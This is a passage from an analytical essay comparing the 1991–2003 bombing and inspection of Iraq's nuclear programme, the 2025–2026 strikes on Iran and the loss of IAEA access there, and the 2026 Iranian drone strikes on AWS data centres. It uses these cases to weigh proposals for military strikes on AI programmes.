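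The count of sites makes the bombing look somewhat worse than it was, because pilots hit some nuclear plants without knowing what they were. They destroyed Ash Sharqat, a uranium enrichment plant that was 85 per cent complete, because it was on the target list as a suspected missile factory. Other important sites suffered little or no damage. Planners added Al Atheer, the centre for designing and building the nuclear bomb, only in the last days of the war. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that the attack had "neutralized" it, but the newspaper's *U.N. Inspectors Find Secret Iraqi Center* reports that it was only lightly bombed. The spokesman also said that nobody had attacked Furat, where Iraq was developing centrifuges, because it had looked like an ordinary factory.

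These results were not due to a shortage of bombs. The coalition flew about 970 strikes against nuclear, chemical and biological targets, most of them against chemical weapons. It needed only about 280 to shut down most of Iraq's electricity supply, much of it within a night or two. The power stations were few, large and fixed, and planners knew where they were.

### Why the enrichment plants went unnoticed

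Iraq's most advanced route to a bomb was electromagnetic isotope separation, a method that American scientists had used in the Second World War. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into curves. The radius r of each curve depends on the atom's mass m:

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

Here B is the strength of the magnetic field, V the voltage that accelerates the atoms and q their charge. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, so the radius of its path is about 0.6 per cent larger. If the radius is one metre, the two isotopes land about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, far enough for separate collectors to catch them. Each machine produces very little, so a weapons programme needs many of them, with huge magnets and a lot of electricity.

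The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives two reasons why intelligence agencies overlooked this work. They thought no country would choose such an outdated method, although the United States had declassified the details years earlier. They also assumed they would quickly detect any plant of that size and power consumption.

Iraq was preparing two such plants, at Ash Sharqat and Tarmiya, that could each have made about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. An American weapons designer who took part in the inspections thought an Iraqi bomb would need about 35 kilograms, which the two plants together would have made in 14 months at full output. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. David Kay had led several of the inspection teams.

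Supporters of strikes on AI programmes make a similar assumption when they argue that a huge data centre that uses so much electricity cannot stay secret. Satellites have improved greatly since 1991, so the failure in Iraq does not show that such a site could escape notice today. But American target files already listed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat before the war. Analysts had seen the buildings and misunderstood their purpose, and better pictures will not always prevent that kind of error.

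### What survived the bombing

Iraq also moved material and equipment during the war. Inspectors learned that it had taken irradiated, highly enriched uranium out of Al Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and put it in pits in the countryside, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The Iraqis volunteered the location and helped check the contents. Many of the air strikes on nuclear sites therefore hit largely empty buildings.

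After the ceasefire, Iraqi crews removed calutron parts from Al Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, buried them, dug them up and drove them from place to place. The coalition had never bombed the burial sites and warehouses that held nuclear equipment or material, according to a CIA account in the Military Health System's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*. Iraq's nuclear scientists were also almost unharmed. American officials quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* warned that Iraq could bring them back together at will if inspections and sanctions ended.

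The inspectors' demolition work gives some idea of how much the bombers left. The inspectors blew up more than 50,000 square metres of factory and laboratory space, and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. These figures cannot show what share had survived, because outsiders had no pre-war inventory. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the air campaign had only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. That seems to understate the damage a little, given the loss of Ash Sharqat and the halt to enrichment work everywhere else. But Iraq kept its experts, much of its equipment and several plants that its enemies had not identified.

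### The hunt for mobile missiles

Iraq fired 88 modified Scud ballistic missiles, a Soviet design, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American planners had expected to destroy the fixed launch sites in the first hours of the war. They attacked those sites, but Iraq fired every missile from mobile launchers, many of which had left their bases by the end of August 1990.

The U.S. Air Force survey counts about 1,460 strikes against the Scud force, of which only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties. The sortie total includes support flights, as well as patrols that found no launcher and bombed something else.

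Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. Investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Iraq declared 19 launchers after the war. Inspectors supervised the destruction of ten and confirmed that Iraq had scrapped the other nine. American analysts had put the prewar number in the mid-thirties, so a few may have been lost in the fighting, but Iraq may also have kept some hidden.

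The false claims arose partly because decoys and other vehicles could look like launchers. Inspectors on the ground could not distinguish the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. At a press conference during the war, American commanders showed a film of what they said were at least three launchers under attack, but the vehicles were probably fuel trucks.

The launchers' speed was another problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing. An aircraft arriving then had to search a circle with a five-mile radius, an area of about 79 square miles. Ten minutes later, a launcher still moving at that speed could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Patrolling crews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it on only eight occasions. The air force had been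 warned of the difficulty by trials in late 1990, when crews with a Scud launcher's exact coordinates still found it "virtually impossible to find" at night.

The hunt may still have limited the damage. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, an average of 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, an average of 1.5. According to the survey, the patrols plausibly caused part of this decline, although the rate rose again towards the end of the war. The comparison with AI is closest for chips already removed and loaded onto lorries, because a data centre itself cannot move after it has been seen.

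### How inspectors took the programme apart

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors powers they had never had in peacetime. Security Council Resolution 687, of April 1991, ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and material within 15 days. The IAEA would inspect them and destroy or remove anything useful for a weapon. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would do the same for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It could also send nuclear inspectors to sites that Iraq had not declared. The IAEA began with a team of six, two of them clerical staff.

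Iraq's first nuclear declaration listed buildings at Al Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, the same two places that had been on the American target list in January. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from IAEA reports, describes how inspectors found the rest.

The first breakthrough came in June 1991, when satellite images from other governments led an inspection team to an army camp where Iraq was hiding calutron equipment. Guards stopped the team at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Senior UN and IAEA officials then flew to Baghdad, and on 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, though it still denied planning to build a bomb.

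Documents exposed that plan in September. Inspectors seized a large collection of papers, but Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and removed the reports on weapon design, overlooking a few. Inspectors then spent several days in a Baghdad car park, refusing to give up the papers they had, until Iraq let them leave with them. The papers proved that Al Atheer was meant to develop and make nuclear weapons. By November inspectors had also traced the makers of some of the imported equipment.

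Inspectors could check many of Iraq's statements against physical evidence. They took samples from materials, work surfaces, air, water and plants, and surveyed sites for radiation from the ground and from aircraft. They interviewed staff at work and examined factory records. Inspections confirmed, for instance, that Iraq had secretly separated about five grams of plutonium at Al Tuwaitha, roughly a thousandth of the smallest amount needed for a bomb.

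By November 1992 the IAEA had finished most of the demolition. It removed the last weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from Iraq in February 1994. Long-term monitoring, including surprise visits to new and familiar sites, was fully working that August.

Four years of intrusive inspections had not revealed all of Iraq's weapons work. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for its past concealment and handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. IAEA officials also learned of a crash effort to build a bomb, begun shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, that neither the bombers nor the inspectors had discovered.

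Sanctions and the threat of renewed attack supported the inspectors throughout, but the threat also made their work harder. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors, and their colleagues withdrew. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1997), Iraq said it had moved equipment to distant sites because it feared American strikes like the 1993 missile attack on its Al-Nida plant, and promised to bring the equipment back. The break lasted 23 days. The IAEA then needed more than 40 inspections to restore its monitoring, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

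### Desert Fox and the end of inspections

Iraq's cooperation broke down again in 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British forces began Operation Desert Fox that night. Over four nights they fired more than 400 cruise missiles, flew several hundred sorties and attacked about 100 targets. These included air defences, command centres, bases of the Republican Guard and the security services, missile plants and an oil refinery. Planners avoided plants that might have been making chemical or biological agents, partly because an attack could have released poison over civilians.

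American commanders estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by one to two years. Little of the nuclear programme was left to attack. According to a later IAEA report, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency had by then destroyed, removed or disabled all of Iraq's means of making useful amounts of weapons-grade material. Any delay from the bombing came with the loss of the inspectors, who were best placed to observe the recovery, and Iraq's purchases for its missile programmes grew after they left.

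UNSCOM never returned, and its successor began work only in November 2002. In the meantime, IAEA staff made occasional visits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to count sealed uranium. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said these visits were no substitute for the broader inspections.

The IAEA had found no sign that Iraq still had a working nuclear programme, but it warned in 1998 that this did not prove that nothing remained. Iraq still had its experts, and probably some of its documents. The Arms Control Association notes that both the IAEA and UNSCOM called their inspections unfinished, though the IAEA had made much more progress.

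### The opposite error

American intelligence badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, but in October 2002 the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* overestimated them. It stated that every key part of Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and that most parts were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. President George W. Bush claimed the same month that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

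Inspectors searched again from late November. Within two months they had made more than 350 visits with unrestricted access and had found no banned weapons, as Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, reported. The weight of that result depended on how likely the inspectors would have been to find a programme if one had existed. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability p that Iraq has a hidden programme, and inspectors have a chance d of finding it if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

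p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 80 per cent and d is 90 per cent, the probability falls to 29 per cent. If d is only 30 per cent, it stays at 74 per cent. Analysts who remembered the buried calutrons had reason to set d low, even though the inspectors of 2002 had far more experience and better access than the first teams in 1991.

Iraq had made the task harder by secretly destroying some of its weapons and records after the 1991 war. Inspectors knew that Iraq had once had the weapons but could not verify that they were gone. An analyst could easily mistake a gap in the accounts for a hidden stockpile.

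The United States invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group reported the following year. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991. According to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), Duelfer blamed the intelligence failure on a lack of "ground truth", because the United States had few sources inside Iraq.

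The same problem could follow a strike on an AI programme. An attacker who knew that a rival had bought 100,000 chips, but found evidence of only 60,000 in the ruins, could not tell whether the other 40,000 had been destroyed or were running elsewhere. It might then bomb more sites, or start a larger war, over chips that the first strike had already destroyed.

### What disarmed Iraq

According to the U.S. Air Force survey, by mid-1992 the inspectors had found and destroyed more of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes than the bombing had. They identified plants that pilots had missed, removed material that Iraq had hidden in the countryside and stayed to watch for any attempt to rebuild.

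Inspectors were in Iraq, and had the powers they did, because Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War. Before the war, the IAEA's ordinary safeguards had missed the enrichment programme. By the time inspections began, bombing had already stopped production and wrecked one of the two main enrichment plants. When Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, American forces were again preparing to invade.

Sanctions also mattered. Duelfer concluded that Iraq's ability to make banned weapons had faded during 12 years of sanctions, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*. From 1998 to 2002, sanctions continued without UN inspectors, which provides a rough test of their effect. Iraq did not restart its nuclear weapons programme in those years, and its ability to do so kept declining. This suggests that once inspectors had removed the key equipment and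 material, sanctions could help prevent rebuilding for several years after the inspectors left. It does not show that sanctions alone would have worked in 1991, when Iraq still had the calutron parts.

Fear of attack seems to have helped inspectors gain entry, although each concession had several causes. But the attack in 1998 ended their access for almost four years. The best-supported explanation is that war made the inspections possible, inspectors did most of the dismantling, and sanctions made it hard to rebuild. Iraq provides no evidence that inspectors could do the same in a country that had not been defeated. A nuclear power that had lost only some of its data centres would be under much less pressure to admit inspectors.

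## What strikes leave behind when inspectors are shut out: Iran, 2025–2026

Inspectors were visiting Iranian nuclear sites almost every day until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed many of the plants they were monitoring. The attacks wrecked every plant where Iran was known to be enriching uranium. They also ended the inspections, whereas Iraq had admitted inspectors because it lost a war. Other governments had relied on the inspections in Iran to learn how much enriched uranium it had and where it was. At the end of November 2026 the IAEA still did not know what had happened to the uranium.

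### What inspectors could count

In June 2025, Iran was running three enrichment plants, two at Natanz in central Iran and one at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of how much enriched uranium Iran held as uranium hexafluoride, the compound centrifuges process as a gas, on the day the attacks began.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium, 13 June 2025 |
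|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Iran had another 834.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in other chemical forms. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the agency estimated those eight from the plants' operating records.

The smaller quantities at the bottom of the table are the most dangerous. A plant typically needs about 145 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram enriched to 60 per cent, but it can need less than two kilograms of that 60 per cent material to make one kilogram at 90 per cent. By the standard measure of enrichment work, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of it could be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough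 for about ten.

Even before the strikes, inspectors had good measurements of the uranium at Iran's declared plants but not of the programme as a whole. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work, and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. For more than four years before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not count the centrifuges Iran was making. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same resolution found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

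Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. It also put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and stopped enriching uranium at Fordow. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

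The main limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and first enriched uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. By early 2025 American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week. The agreement had removed most of Iran's enriched uranium and left some centrifuges running under inspection. The 2025 strikes instead destroyed the enrichment plants, while most of the enriched uranium probably survived.

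### The two rounds of bombing

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles struck Isfahan, Iran's centre for uranium processing and fuel work. The IAEA judges that the June attacks affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material: the three working enrichment plants and four plants at Isfahan. The attacks also hit an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were unharmed.

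The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a war in which Iranian drones also struck data centres in the Gulf. Within days, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. In late March an attack severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Iran also reported attacks on the site of its working power reactor at Bushehr, where satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that specialises in nuclear programmes, also lists attacks on a uranium-ore processing plant at Ardakan and, for the second time, a centrifuge factory at Karaj.

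The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (19 November 2026) says that neither the United States nor Israel had launched major strikes on Iran's nuclear sites since the 12-day campaign of 2025. This claim is hard to reconcile with the heavy damage at Khondab, but it fits the enrichment plants, which the 2025 strikes had already disabled. The heaviest fighting ended in April, although the United States and Iran still had no settlement in November.

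The attacks affected the parts of the programme very differently.

| Part of the programme | Before June 2025 | What outsiders knew in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Three running, a fourth just declared | Three destroyed or badly damaged; the fourth not located |
| Centrifuge manufacture | No IAEA access since February 2021 | Known factories bombed; number of surviving machines unknown |
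| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg | Much of it probably survived; amount and location unverified |
| Less enriched uranium hexafluoride | 8,599.6 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| Staff and knowledge | A workforce with decades of experience | Some leading scientists dead; most of the expertise probably intact |

Israel also tried to destroy some of Iran's expertise. In June 2025 its ambassador to France said Israeli attacks had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers. Losing senior people can slow the work, especially weapon design, in which few specialists have experience. But Iran had run centrifuges for about two decades, and operating them did not depend on the people killed.

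### How long a delay?

Trump announced on the night of the American attack that it had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Within days, reporters obtained a preliminary assessment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The CIA director responded that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, probably closer to two.

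Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in late June that the damage was severe but not total, and that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. That is compatible with the CIA's view, because a few rows of centrifuges in a new hall are much easier to set up than a plant the size of Natanz. Estimates in years may refer to restoring what was lost rather than resuming some enrichment. The time needed to resume can matter more to an attacker worried about a bomb, since Iran already had uranium that needed little further enrichment.

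Analysts who had not been inside the plants based these estimates on satellite images, intercepted communications and calculations of what the bombs should have done underground. The IAEA has since said little about the condition of the damaged sites, and the Institute for Science and International Security criticises it for publishing only a list of sites "affected by the attacks" when much more detail is public. The agency's caution is defensible because it has seen activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images but cannot confirm the purpose of that activity without access.

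Washington's actions since then do not fit well with a long-lasting setback. Trump justified the war of 2026 as a way to prevent an Iranian bomb, eight months after declaring the enrichment plants obliterated. The State Department later offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American officials still had important questions about the programme. Neither action proves that the programme had recovered, and governments have other reasons for war.

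The Pentagon's estimated delay of one to two years from June 2025 would end between June 2026 and June 2027. By mid-November 2026, 17 months had passed, so Iran could already have made up the lost time if the short end of that range is right. The second round of attacks may have added to the delay. Iran may also have chosen not to rebuild, in which case the estimate shows only how soon it could have recovered.

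### The missing uranium

Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium can be stored in cylinders small enough to fit in a car, and a few lorries could carry all of it. The IAEA knew that Iran kept some in tunnels at Isfahan, and Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was still there. The Institute for Science and International Security lists other places where some may be buried, including Fordow, an older tunnel site at Natanz and a fortified complex nearby called Pickaxe Mountain.

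Uranium behind collapsed tunnels is harder to use, but only until someone digs it out. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked for an inspection. The vehicles could have been carrying uranium, removing rubble or strengthening the entrance against another attack, and the images could not show which.

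The inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge of this material. According to the IAEA's earlier report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency tries to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect within one month if enough for a bomb has gone missing. By November 2026, it had been unable to check this material for 17 months.

To restore the record, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the uranium. If they returned and accounted for nine-tenths of the 440.9 kilograms, 44 kilograms would still be missing, slightly more than the agency's yardstick for one bomb. Iran might say, perhaps truthfully, that the missing cylinders had burst or lay under rock. Inspectors would have to dig, take samples and compare the results with old records before they could accept that answer. An attacker that wanted to rule out even a single bomb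 would also have to know what happened to more than 90 per cent of the stock.

### How inspections ended

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Only afterwards, on 2 July, did Iran's president sign a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the news channel Iran International, Grossi told the Board of Governors that such a law could create obligations inside Iran but not for the IAEA. He was legally right, because Iran had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the agency could not enter a site without Iran's permission.

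Inspectors regained some access within weeks. They visited the Bushehr power plant in late August, and on 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting every declared facility, including the bombed ones. By mid-November inspectors had been to seven of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the damaged ones.

The Cairo agreement soon broke down over sanctions. France, Germany and Britain had asked for the return of the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and these took effect again on 28 September. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that Iran said it would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA Board passed a resolution calling for full reporting on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement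 the same day.

Even so, Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited every such site at least once since the strikes, except for an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. The new war then halted inspections again. Iran had let inspectors into the sites that mattered least and kept them out of those that held the uranium, which is evidence against a complete and lasting shutdown of access in July 2025. Each new confrontation reduced what inspectors could see.

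In June 2026, diplomacy briefly seemed to offer inspectors a way back. The IAEA inspected Bushehr at the start of the month. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (Tabnak, 2026), an Iranian news site's condensed Persian version of the IAEA's November report, describes a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. Under the memorandum, a final agreement would decide the fate of the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute the uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, predicted his inspectors would get into the enrichment sites. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over.

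On 9 September 2026 the Board asked Grossi to report Iran's breach to the UN Security Council. Farrey (2026), speaking for France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, said that the agency's statute required this step and that the Board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time. The report was likely to have little practical effect, because Russia and China can veto new measures in the Council and both support Iran's conditions. According to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*, the three governments say that full inspections can resume only when hostilities have ended and Iran has convincing guarantees against further attack.

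Iran also argues that its enemies could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. It told the Board in November that it had no solid guarantee against this, since the United States sits on the Board and would learn what inspectors found. The timing of the attacks explains why this argument appeals to Iranian officials. The Board found Iran non-compliant one day before Israel attacked in June 2025, and the IAEA completed a critical quarterly report on 27 February 2026, one day before the next war. This timing does not show that inspectors supplied the targets, or that either the finding or the report led to an attack, since operations of that size take far longer than a day to prepare.

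The four Western governments reply that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged plants. They are probably right, but this does not answer Iran's main objection. An owner that expects another strike has a military reason to hide what survived the last one, whether or not it is breaking the rules.

This is a problem for the proposal that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections of one another's AI projects. The threat may give them leverage until someone carries it out. After that, the project's owner may treat every inspector as a scout for the next attack. A state that attacked AI data centres would have no inspections to lose, but it would also lack the baseline that the IAEA had for Iran's uranium.

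### The plant at Isfahan

The hardest site to assess is the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which nobody from the IAEA has ever visited. Iran notified the agency of the plant, its fourth for enrichment, on 12 June 2025, hours after the Board's resolution. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the plant was built, was in a secure place and would start enriching once workers had installed its centrifuges. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but the agency cancelled the visit when the bombing began that day.

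The agency knew so little about the plant partly because of a dispute over when Iran must declare new facilities. The current rule requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build. In 2021 Iran stopped applying this rule and returned to an earlier version, which normally lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says Iran had no right to change the rule by itself. Under the earlier version, a plant declared on 12 June 2025 would normally have received no uranium before December. Together with Eslami's statement, this suggests the plant was probably not operating when it was bombed, but no inspector has confirmed that.

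The enrichment plant's location is also uncertain. In September 2025, Iran International reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had interpreted the IAEA as saying that Iran was declaring the plant at a nuclear fuel company's site. More recently, diplomats have said they think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's whereabouts and condition were still unknown.

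In February 2026 Iran said the plant had come under military attack, but not where it was, how badly it was damaged or whether it had contained uranium. The IAEA offered to start by examining the design in an office in Tehran, which would not have required visiting a bombed site, but Iran did not take up the offer. In its report of 13 November 2026 (GOV/2026/63), the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" and still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

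The plant may be an empty hall, a ruin behind a blocked tunnel, or a working facility with some of the 60 per cent uranium inside. Bombing the Isfahan tunnels again might destroy the plant or miss it altogether. Unlike Iraq, which hid the purpose of its enrichment plants, Iran announced this one, but eighteen months later outsiders still cannot tell whether it exists.

New construction adds to the uncertainty. On 25 November the Institute for Science and International Security reported unusually fast work at a fortified mountain site near Behjatabad, about halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) relays its findings. Earth-moving began in December 2025, excavated rock appeared beside the tunnels in April 2026, and the outer fence will enclose about 50 square kilometres. Satellites found the project and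 dated it almost to the week, but did not establish its purpose. The institute thinks the site may be for missiles or other major weapons but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose, and it does not say that the site is connected with the missing enrichment plant.

Four days later Eslami said that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. He added that the IAEA cannot demand access to places under attack while refusing to condemn the attackers (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). His explanation is plausible for some of the later work, but it cannot account for all the digging, because Fordow and Natanz were underground long before 2025. Sceptics of strikes on AI projects predict that data centre owners would also respond to threats by building underground.

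### Two readings of the same facts

Supporters of the strikes can point to a large physical result. Iran had three working enrichment plants on 12 June 2025 and no known working plant two weeks later. Iranian officials have said that the damage stopped enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. To enrich natural uranium on the old scale again, Iran would have to assemble thousands of centrifuges, a large hall and a steady supply of uranium gas under American and Israeli satellite surveillance. No public evidence suggests that it has done so. If the aim was to stop Iran from adding more bombs' worth of material to its stock, the strikes seem to have achieved it so far.

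Critics answer that the uranium already in stock was the more immediate danger, and that the attacks left outsiders unable to measure it. Turning that stock into weapons-grade uranium would take about a hundredth of the work Iran had already done, and a small plant could do it. Nobody can rule out that Iran has one, because inspectors lost sight of centrifuge production in 2021 and, in 2025, of everything else that mattered. Before the strikes, governments could expect inspectors to notice quickly if Iran removed the 60 per cent uranium from a declared site. Now they depend on spies, satellites and a cash reward.

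The evidence supports both readings, because one is about how fast Iran can make enriched uranium and the other is about the uranium it already has. The first is better established as an account of what the bombs did. The second identifies the greater remaining risk, although it is easy to overstate. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes Grossi's statement in the November report that the agency cannot conclude "that there has been no diversion". This lack of evidence does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. Iran may have left the cylinders where they were because it feared that moving them would bring another attack. Analysts who treated gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of hidden weapons before 2003 were wrong.

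Iran was not known to have built a bomb by the end of November 2026, but that is weak evidence that the strikes worked. American intelligence had judged before June 2025 that Iran was not building one, so it might not have built one even without an attack. The strikes more clearly gained time, which the memorandum of June 2026 was an attempt to use. Iran would have diluted the uranium while inspectors watched, but the memorandum lasted three weeks.

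## How long a struck data centre stays out of action

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attacks of 2026 by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. In March and April, Iranian drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. These were the first known military strikes on a major cloud company's data centres. More than six months later, AWS had not restored the worst-hit sites, but most of its customers were running their work in other countries.

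### The attacks of March and April 2026

AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites no more than 100 kilometres apart, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*. A fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. The UAE and Bahrain regions had three zones each.

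AWS posted notices to customers during the attacks, and monitoring services kept copies. The UAE notices in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) begin on the afternoon of 1 March, when what AWS called "objects" hit a data centre and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power. Within minutes, a zone in Bahrain also failed, according to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Early on 3 March, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another drone had damaged a Bahrain facility by coming down nearby.

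On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed reports of a second disruption to AWS's Bahrain region that month, again linked to drones. In early April a second zone failed, and the whole region went out of service. Kong, a software company that used the region, told customers on 2 April that it could not predict when its service would return (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

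AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* adds that cooling systems broke down. The near miss in Bahrain shows that a data centre can fail without a direct hit.

### Why the repair took so long

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first UAE zone |
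| 2 March | At least a day, in both countries |
| 3 March | A "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months, with billing suspended |
| 15 September | No way to restore what existed only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain |

On the first day, AWS was waiting for permission to switch the power back on. By the second, it was planning repairs to buildings, cooling and power systems, and checking that its staff could work safely. By late April, it expected restoration to take months, its longest estimate, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Even that may prove too short. In September, AWS said it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". It promised the next update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain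 data network* (2026).

AWS still called its Bahrain region unavailable on 30 April, according to notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, although Pingoru lists the incident there as resolved on 21 April and Tom's Hardware described both the Bahrain and UAE regions as partly working. The UAE region did keep running some work. Its third zone operated normally in early March, but the September notice lists it among the affected zones without explanation.

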